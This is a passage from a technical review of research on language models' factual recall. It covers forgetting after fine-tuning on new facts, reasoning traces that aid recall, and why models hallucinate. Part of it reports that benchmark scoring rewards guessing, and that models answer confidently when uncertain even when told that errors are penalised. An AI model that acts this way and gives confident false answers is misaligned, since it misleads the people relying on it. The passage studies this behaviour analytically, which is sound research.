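The first prediction does not hold when we put the measured similarities into the formula. For a million codes with an average similarity of 0.45, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000, because no similarity is above 1. The codes should therefore have caused far more forgetting, but they caused a drop of 4 points, compared with 10 for the name-like places. Kaplan and colleagues call the formula qualitative and say that it predicts only which conditions cause more forgetting,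 but they apply it to the number of new facts as well as to their similarity. With the measured similarities, it ranks these two conditions in the wrong order. Much of the similarity they measured may be common to all inputs and irrelevant to recall. Until someone measures the overlap that affects recall, the formula explains the effect of similarity better than the combined effect of similarity and the number of facts.

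### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If new facts do damage by shifting the answers to old questions, it should help to hold those answers in place. Kaplan and colleagues did this with *self-distillation*, which works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy of it, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and new facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities for the next token move away from the teacher's.

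The total loss is L = L_task + λ × L_distill. The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and the second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the teacher's. The researchers set λ, the weight of the second term, to 1. The model forgot more with lower values and learned the new facts more slowly with higher ones.

They compared this with methods that restrict the weights instead, such as freezing part of the model. Language models have *attention* layers, which carry information between tokens, and *feed-forward* layers, which process each token separately. Earlier research has linked the feed-forward layers to stored facts.

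| Method (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Train only the feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Train only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Penalise distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Train a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
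| Ordinary fine-tuning without new facts | None shown | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model learns almost no new ones. That suits a developer who only wants to teach a format. However, the paper is inconsistent about how much of the attention layers can be trained safely. Its figures for the small model show that training all of them is safe, but a passage about the larger models says that old facts were protected only when training was limited to a single part of those layers.

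Self-distillation is the only method in the table with which the model learns most of the new facts and keeps most of its accuracy on old ones. This is further evidence against the capacity explanation, since the model stored nearly as many new facts while losing much less accuracy on old ones. It doesn't separate interference from imitation so clearly, because penalizing changes to the output probabilities would also limit a growing habit of guessing.

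The penalty worked as well as the full version when the researchers applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens. When they applied it to 76 random tokens instead, the model forgot as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting old facts therefore seems to depend on preserving the order of the plausible answers, and limiting change in general is not enough.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried realistic data, 15,000 examples from the instruction set Alpaca. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest that any run had reached, compared with 1.7 points after self-distillation. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's original accuracy by only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. New facts in ordinary instruction data may do much less harm than a training set in which half the examples contain new facts.

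### When every fact of one kind is new

In all these experiments, the overall share of new facts matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the distribution of new facts matters too. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and called these attributes types of knowledge. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 people so that the model would know those facts. They used half of these people for fine-tuning and half for testing, and kept the remaining 1,000 as a source of new facts.

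In the main comparison, Dang and colleagues replaced a growing share of one type of fact, such as subjects of study, with facts about the unknown people. One version of the fine-tuning set kept the remaining known facts of that type, and the other removed them. When the known facts were kept, accuracy declined slowly until new facts dominated the type. When they were removed, the model did badly even if only 5% of the original number had been replaced.

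This may help explain why Gekhman and colleagues' regression underestimated the damage at 100% Unknown. In all their other mixtures, every relation contained Known examples.

But removing the known facts also removes the model's only examples of how to answer such questions from memory. Training on a set with no questions about subjects of study would show how much of the damage comes from losing these examples. That loss can't explain all of the damage, because accuracy also fell on real facts from EntityQuestions, which neither version of the set contained.

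Dang and colleagues then measured how much the model attended to the person's name when it began its answer. As the share of new facts rose, attention to the name and accuracy both fell. To test whether the drop in attention caused the drop in accuracy, they penalised changes to the output of the attention layers during training. With this penalty, accuracy fell much less on the affected type and on EntityQuestions. However, attention to names still fell on some of the test sets, so the result is stronger evidence that the attention layers play a role than that reduced attention to names causes the drop in accuracy.

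The damage also spread more between tasks with similar wording than between tasks with the same meaning. After training on new facts in one reasoning task, accuracy on that task was 25.6 points lower than after training on known facts. It was 16.6 points lower on a task with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7 points lower on one with the same meaning but different wording.

This need not conflict with the result for random codes, because the two studies varied different things. Kaplan and colleagues varied the names and kept the question fixed, and the random codes did almost no damage even though the questions about them had exactly the same wording as the questions about real places. Dang and colleagues varied the question and drew all the names from the same lists. Each study found that the thing it varied makes a difference. The imitation explanation also remains open, because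 it describes something close to a model that pays less attention to the name and answers from the wording of the question.

### Are the lost facts gone?

A fine-tuned model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the fact or may only fail to produce it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second in *Knowing but Not Saying*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions with explanations, then tested it on general trivia. The share of its TriviaQA answers that exactly matched an accepted answer fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed about the same.

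The two tests cover different facts, so the researchers also asked about the same facts in both forms. Exact matches on these facts fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but accuracy barely changed when the model could choose from a list. The researchers conclude that the model still recognises facts that it can no longer produce. Davidson and colleagues similarly found that their models could verify invented facts for longer than they could state them.

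Their own error analysis undermines much of this. They read 300 answers that had been right before fine-tuning and counted as wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the problem was format or length. The model had learned from the medical data to add explanations, and in one example it gave the right answer first and then kept going. Exact matching counts such answers as errors, although they are neither hallucinations nor failures of recall. Putting four solved questions in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers.

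Recognition sometimes declined too. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the multiple-choice score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.8 to 49.0. Chen and colleagues did not sort their medical examples into Known and Unknown, so we can't tell whether new facts caused any of the damage. In the experiments by Gekhman and Kaplan and their colleagues, training and test questions had the same short format, so long-winded answers probably don't explain the losses there.

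Dang and colleagues tried a repair that gives better evidence that facts survive. They trained a model entirely on new facts, then added a small number of known ones at the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in from the start worked less well, so placing them at the end mattered.

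The added facts were about people who weren't in the test, so they couldn't have retaught the model the test answers. Most of the answers it had stopped giving must therefore still have been stored in its weights. But Dang and colleagues trained for only three epochs by default, too few for the model to learn most of the new facts. The same repair might recover less from a model trained for 50 epochs, like the one whose accuracy fell to 25.8%.

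## Why does reasoning help a model recall simple facts?

Fine-tuning can make a model stop giving answers that are still in its weights. Calderon and colleagues found that letting a model write a reasoning trace before it answers can have the opposite effect, helping it give facts that it had encoded but otherwise failed to recall. We would expect reasoning to help with a mathematics problem, which a model can solve one step at a time, but a question such as "Who is the author of this book?" has no steps to work through.

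In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested several explanations using three hybrid models, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open model Qwen3-32B. Both modes use the same weights, so a difference in their results can't come from one having stored more facts. Without a search tool, each model answered 1,000 template questions from EntityQuestions and 1,000 from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of short, hard factual questions.

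Pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, was higher with reasoning for all three models on both datasets. The gap often widened as *k* grew towards 100, and reasoning nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen on SimpleQA Verified. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model reach answers it almost never produces otherwise.

Qwen's gain may be partly due to the sampling settings. Following the developer's advice, the researchers limited sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability with reasoning on, but only 80% with it off. The stricter limit removes rare answers, which lowers pass@k at large *k*. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes, and the researchers used only this model in their later experiments on the reasoning traces.

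### Are some of the questions secretly complex?

Reasoning might help because some questions do have several steps. SimpleQA Verified labels each question for this, and 903 of the 1,000 need only one step. Gekhman and colleagues called a question complex if its labels said that it needed several steps or some reasoning, and compared the benefit of reasoning on complex and simple questions. They summarised the benefit as

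Ω = Σ k × g(k) / Σ k

where g(k) is the relative gain in pass@k from reasoning and the sums run from 1 to 100. Half of the total weight falls on values of *k* above 70, so Ω mostly measures whether reasoning helps when the model has many attempts.

Complex questions did not benefit more from reasoning than simple ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. But there were few complex questions, so the intervals were wide, and a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The EntityQuestions results are better evidence, because reasoning still helped even though every question in that dataset has a single step.

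Ω was higher for weaker models, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that these models have more hidden knowledge for reasoning to bring out. This explanation is hard to judge because Ω measures relative gain, so the same number of extra correct answers counts for more in a model that started lower. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as a gain of 50%, while a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

### Extra computation

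A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A reasoning trace adds hundreds of tokens before the answer, and the model can use the extra computation to refine its prediction, regardless of what the trace means. If this extra computation explains the benefit, a meaningless trace should also improve recall.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced each trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. This table gives the accuracy of a single sampled answer:

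| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated to the original length | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The model might also do better just because reasoning is switched on, for instance if its training contained more examples in that mode. To test this, the researchers added a control in which the trace contained "Let me think." only once. The model consistently did better with the long trace, which repeated the phrase, than with the short one. Both used the same mode and the same words, so the difference must come from the length.

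The length of the original trace could itself carry information, since a model may write more about some questions than others. Another experiment avoids this by giving every question a meaningless trace of the same fixed length. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of this extra computation grew, with some fluctuation, up to 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. In its trace, it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the long meaningless trace, and gave a wrong answer with the single sentence. The example illustrates the effect well, but a model choosing between neighbouring years will sometimes be right by luck.

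At large *k*, no meaningless trace did as well as ordinary reasoning, so Gekhman and colleagues looked for a second cause, to which they attribute most of the benefit. For a single answer, however, the meaningless trace in the table recovered about three-quarters of the gain on SimpleQA Verified and almost nine-tenths on EntityQuestions. These shares are rough, because the figures for ordinary reasoning leave out 25 and 39 of the questions, respectively, and they include any benefit of the mode itself. Still, someone who asks a question once may get most of the benefit from the extra tokens, and the content of the trace may matter more over many attempts.

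### Recalling related facts

The traces rarely contained logical steps, but they often contained possible answers, search plans or facts related to the question. In people, thinking of one concept can make related ones easier to recall, which psychologists call priming. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that a model's own statements have a similar effect, which they called *factual priming*.

They tested it by separating the facts from the rest of the trace:

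1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every self-contained fact from the trace.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that gave away the answer. It did this once for the gold answer and once for the answer the model had originally given.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again, once with reasoning on and the list in place of its trace, and once with reasoning off and the list in the prompt.

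A list of facts also adds tokens, so each version had a control of equal length. With reasoning on, the control was again "Let me think." With reasoning off, it was a repeated statement that the context contained no factual information.

The facts helped much more than the controls in both modes. On EntityQuestions, the list with reasoning on did as well as the full trace and used far fewer tokens.

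In one example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered Jitari Malla with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model that list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

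A list like this may make Birendra easier to recall, or it may rule out the kings it assigns to other places. The step that removed revealing statements kept facts that mentioned the answer in another context, so on some questions the model could have picked the answer from the list. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by deleting every fact that contained the answer. The benefit shrank but was still well above the control, so the list can help even when it doesn't contain the answer.

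It is harder to tell whether the facts lead the model to the answer, because the model may recall the answer early in its trace and then add facts that fit it. For example, a trace that has already reached Birendra is more likely to mention his family, and a list of those facts would point back to him. The facts would then help the second run even though they had not helped the first. An experiment could test this by supplying only the facts that the model stated before it first mentioned the answer. Another could supply true facts from an unrelated question. The present controls contain no facts, so they can't show that the facts have to be related.

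Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained one model to add generated facts to a short list of retrieved ones. A second model, with fixed weights, answered from the extended list, and the first model earned a reward when the answer was correct. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%, but on three sets of single-step questions the gains were only 0.8 to 2.4 points. The reward did not discourage the first model from adding the answer itself, so the gains are weak evidence for priming by related facts.

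### What if the recalled facts are false?

A model can also prime itself with false facts. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact extracted from 100 reasoning traces per question. They dropped traces with no facts or with unverifiable ones. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

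The researchers instructed the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so a true but obscure fact could be marked incorrect. This could have inflated these gaps, because obscure subjects also produce more wrong answers. The researchers read ten facts marked correct and ten marked incorrect, and agreed with every label. However, ten agreements out of ten are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% among the facts marked incorrect.

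Question difficulty is a bigger confounder, because a hard question can produce both false facts and wrong answers. To remove it, Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question, keeping only questions with at least ten traces with false facts and at least ten without. For each question, they plotted the share of correct answers from traces with false facts against the share from traces without them. They reason that the fitted line should have a slope of 1 if false facts make no difference. The slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, which they take as evidence that false facts make a correct answer less likely.

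But a slope below 1 can also come from noise. When the horizontal values are estimates from small samples, some are too high and others too low by chance, and this flattens the fitted line. Suppose that false facts have no effect, that the true share of correct answers averages 50% across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that we estimate each horizontal value from ten traces. The variance of the true shares is 0.09 and the sampling noise adds 0.016 on average, so the expected slope is

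0.09 / (0.09 + 0.016) = 0.85

which is almost exactly what Gekhman and colleagues found. Many questions probably had more than ten clean traces, and with 30 the expected slope would be 0.94. Noise may therefore explain only part of the result. The researchers also removed questions that the model always or never answered correctly with both kinds of trace. Those points lie at the two ends of the line with slope 1, so removing them can lower the slope further.

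The average difference between the two shares would be a better measure, because random errors in the shares cancel out when we average over questions. Gekhman and colleagues report only the slopes. But another of their analyses contains a similar comparison. They simulated a system that chooses at random among some of a question's traces, and averaged its accuracy over the questions:

| Traces to choose from | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
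|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only traces whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The rows all cover the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the differences between them. Choosing only clean traces, rather than all traces with facts, added 1.1 and 1.4 points. If half of the traces with facts contained an error, clean traces would score about two to three points higher on average than the others. False facts seem to go with wrong answers on the same question, but the link is far weaker than the original gaps of 15 and 39 points suggest.

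Even this doesn't show that the false facts cause the wrong answers, because a model may reach a wrong answer first and then generate false details to support it. Gekhman and colleagues could test the causal claim with their own method by changing one true fact in a list to a false one and having the model answer again.

The last row of the table suggests modest relative gains in accuracy of 12% and 5%. A system could not easily use this method as it stands, because checking the facts would require a web search, and the same search could find the answer. The researchers suggest rewarding models during training for traces with correct facts.

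### Training a model to recall

The models in these experiments learned to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, so they may not reason about facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) first tested whether the instruction "think step-by-step" still helps models that already reason by default. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly without reasoning, 60.1% with reasoning, and 61.2% with both reasoning and the instruction. Across four models and two sets of factual questions, the instruction raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

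Ma and Hewitt report that the instruction helps with facts but not with mathematics, and infer that, by default, models don't reason about facts as well as they can. Three of the four models got slightly worse at mathematics, but the contrast doesn't hold for GPT-5.2, the strongest, which improved by 1.2 points in mathematics and by 0.7 and 1.1 points on the factual questions.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The score depended on the answer and its format, not on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also rose on other question sets, by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA. A gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

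The traces did not look much better after training. They grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and where training had corrected an answer, the model often just stated the right answer earlier. It is therefore unclear whether the training improved the reasoning or made the facts easier to recall directly.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that had to answer without any reasoning. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewarded each answer only for being correct, and removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions. Accuracy improved by an average of about 10 points across TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. For example, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve on SimpleQA, where the models had answered at most 5.4% of questions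 correctly. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve factual answers without improving reasoning.

To find out which answers it had improved, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original models. They then looked at questions that a model had first got wrong under greedy decoding, and counted how many it got right after training:

| Correct answers among 128 samples before training | Questions corrected by training |
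|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

Training mostly helped with correct answers that the model already gave sometimes. Pass@k showed the same pattern, since one or two attempts after training often did as well as 16 or 32 before it, but the difference was much smaller by 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that training makes existing answers more likely and does not add facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, which used different models and questions, the benefit of reasoning instead persisted or grew up to 100 attempts.

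Questions that the original model never answered correctly in 128 attempts were the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. An equally large set of questions that the model usually got right gave only 31%. Yang and colleagues explain that a rare correct answer sometimes appears during training, and the reward then makes it more likely.

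Some of the improvement may come from answers that are easier to grade. The researchers compared their grader, another language model, with people on 200 answers. The grader agreed with people on 89% of answers before training and 95% after, and in every disagreement it had marked a correct answer wrong. If the sample is representative, about six points of the measured improvement would therefore come from better grading. That estimate is uncertain because the sample is small, but it is large compared with an average gain of 10 points.

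### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Several reports appear to contradict all this. In its 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI compared o3 with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

| | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
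| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |

The newer model gave twice as many wrong answers about people, but also more correct ones, because it answered far more of the questions. OpenAI says the cause needs more research. Both models reason, so comparing them can't show what reasoning does, but it does show that a model can recall more facts and also hallucinate more.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found much higher hallucination rates in models with extra reasoning training than in related ordinary models. But one of their tests, TruthfulQA, is built around common misconceptions, and another asks the model to choose between two proposed answers, so neither mainly measures whether a model can produce an obscure fact. This matters when comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model. Li and Ng found more hallucination in R1, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in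 *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for V3.

Yao and colleagues found that the effect depends on how developers train a model to reason. Four models trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning were more accurate than their comparison models. Models with only one of these kinds of training were mostly less accurate, some by a wide margin. MiMo-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.4% to 15.5% after reinforcement learning alone.

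Most of these comparisons change the model's weights as well as whether it reasons, so a decline could mean that the model lost facts or that it became worse at answering. The exception is Yao and colleagues' test of Qwen3-32B, which used the same model with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA and from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA, in line with *Thinking to Recall*. But accuracy alone can't show whether a model hallucinates less, because a model that stops saying "I don't know" can give more correct answers and more false ones.

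*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models with shorter and longer reasoning, and counted correct, wrong and declined answers separately. Most of the models were told to answer only when sure. Longer reasoning rarely made a model consistently more accurate, and it often led to more false answers. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's new false answers were to questions it had declined with shorter reasoning. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers after longer reasoning, but 93% of the avoided errors had become refusals.

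In one case, GPT-OSS-20B first wrote that someone had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then claimed that supporting sources existed, and finally gave the wrong year fairly confidently. Zhao and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning strengthens early mistakes in this way. As evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through a trace with little reasoning, but 17% of the way through one with the most. That measure is misleading because an answer that appears after the same number of tokens is a smaller percentage of the way through a longer trace.

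They also give a theoretical reason why longer reasoning should stop helping. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question, *M* the trained model and *R* its final response. Whatever the model writes to itself depends only on the question and its weights, so

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, given the question. Reasoning can't supply a fact about which the weights contain no information. This is compatible with the gains in *Thinking to Recall*, because the limit applies to what the weights contain, and a quick answer may use only part of it.

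Zhao and colleagues note that some reasoning can still be better than none. They compared shorter reasoning with longer reasoning and found that accuracy stayed flat, which resembles the decline that Gekhman and colleagues saw with very long meaningless traces. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is the share it answers multiplied by the error rate among those answers. If longer reasoning makes a model answer 90% of questions instead of 60%, and the error rate stays at 50%, wrong answers rise from 30% to 45% of all questions, even though the model recalls facts just as reliably when it answers.

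## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

Longer reasoning can lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Researchers have offered three explanations for why a model answers at all when it has no stored fact, and all of them could be true. Pre-training may teach a model to produce plausible statements whether or not it has learned them. The usual scoring rules give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". The internal signal that should stop a model from answering may respond to a familiar name even when the fact is missing.

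### Facts that appear only once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model trained on ideal text should still produce false statements. Their argument uses Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in a large sample of text are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about a fifth of the birthday statements in new text will be about people missing from the sample. A model that imitates the text well will state birthdays for such people about as often as the text does. It has no way to pick the right date out of 365, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

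In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions, and to training text that contains some "I don't know" answers. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, so no pattern helps the model to work it out.
- Every training example gives either the correct answer or "I don't know".
- There is only one way to write each answer.
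- The test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

Let *N* be the number of training examples and *E* the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The error rate is the probability that an answer sampled from the model is false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model's output and the training text contain answers that the model assigns a probability above 1/*E*. Pre-training should keep δ small, because if δ were large, just scaling those probabilities up or down could lower the loss.

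If 20 million of 100 million birthday examples concern people whose birthday appears only once, *sr* is 0.20. *E* is 364, so the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% minus δ. With one million examples and the same singleton rate, the bound falls to about 8% minus δ. With ten thousand, the third term alone is larger than 0.20, so the bound is negative and gives no information. The common summary, that a model hallucinates on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear once, holds only for very large samples.

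That summary is also easy to misread, because the singleton rate is a share of examples, not of people. If the text gives 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's birthdays ten times each, 20% of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20/820, or 2.4%.

The theorem applies to any model, but it guarantees errors only for well-calibrated ones. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors and has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point to measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that its calibration was good after pre-training and worse after reinforcement learning. The theorem can explain how the tendency to make things up arises, but not why a finished assistant still has it.

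The singleton-rate argument also leaves some errors unexplained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most books and articles appear in many places on the web, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

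### A test with film records

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data and measured how often models hallucinated. Each fact was a film record listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each record a random number of times, drew 10,000 records from these copies and used them to train a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. Bigram models take so little compute that a researcher can train thousands. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and the researchers counted a record as a hallucination if it matched no real one.

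As the share of records seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem's bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose, so a slope of one half is compatible with the theorem, but so are many other slopes. The theorem predicted the direction of the result but not its size, so Miao and Kearns treat it as a qualitative guide.

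The design also has a confounder. The sample size was fixed, so samples with fewer repeats contained more distinct records. A bigram model makes errors by crossing from one record to another that shares an item, for instance by following an actor into someone else's film, and more distinct records give it more places to cross. Suppose every record in a sample appears once, and we duplicate the whole sample. The singleton rate would drop from 100% to 0, but the bigram model's probabilities, and so its hallucinations, would stay the same. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a random sample. But it means that once-seen facts indicate how much the sample leaves out, and that seeing a fact a second time doesn't necessarily reduce hallucinations.

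In a second experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton rate fixed and changed the model's calibration. They counted some training records twice, which made the model overconfident about them. Double-counting about 6% of a 5,000-record sample halved the hallucination rate in some cases. This fits the theorem, under which a less calibrated model can hallucinate less.

The researchers then fine-tuned four older transformer models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut T5-Small's hallucination rate by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%. The theorem sets a minimum error rate, so it can't explain why the same change helps one kind of model and harms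 another. The singleton rates also left out the large amount of text the models were trained on before the experiment. Independent replication would help, especially because the paper's listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, appear to be the two people who proved the original theorem.

### What a guess is worth

Later training could teach a model to decline, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" less credit than a passable answer that contains false statements.

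A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). If we want answering to pay only above a confidence of *t*, we set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

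L = t/(1 − t)

For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should not. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67% confidence. Ordinary marking corresponds to *t* = 0.

Penalties of this kind are old. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty rule, so that a model can guess in an exam and decline to guess elsewhere.

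### Changing the rule

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA. They gave two OpenAI models the questions alone, then with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
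| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini went from declining most questions to answering almost all of them. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so the instruction caused the change. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Without the instruction, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini.

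In February 2026 the researchers also ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. With one exception, the models declined more often as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. Stating the rule helps, but these models still answer far too often, either because they have a habit of answering that an instruction can't fully override or because they can't tell which of their answers are wrong.

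The same experiment looked at why a developer might not adopt a known remedy. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they did not. These are the results without any stated rule. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so rounding may put them off by a point:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
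|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but one who subtracts a point for each error would adopt it for all four. When the question stated the rule, using the check did better even with no penalty. That result is weaker evidence for the check, because with no penalty the researchers replaced it with one that picked the better of the two answers and never declined.

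None of this shows that scoring rules *gave* models their habit of guessing. For that, someone has to change the reward during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did so in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their models gave an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and reinforcement learning rewarded them with

c − (q − c)²

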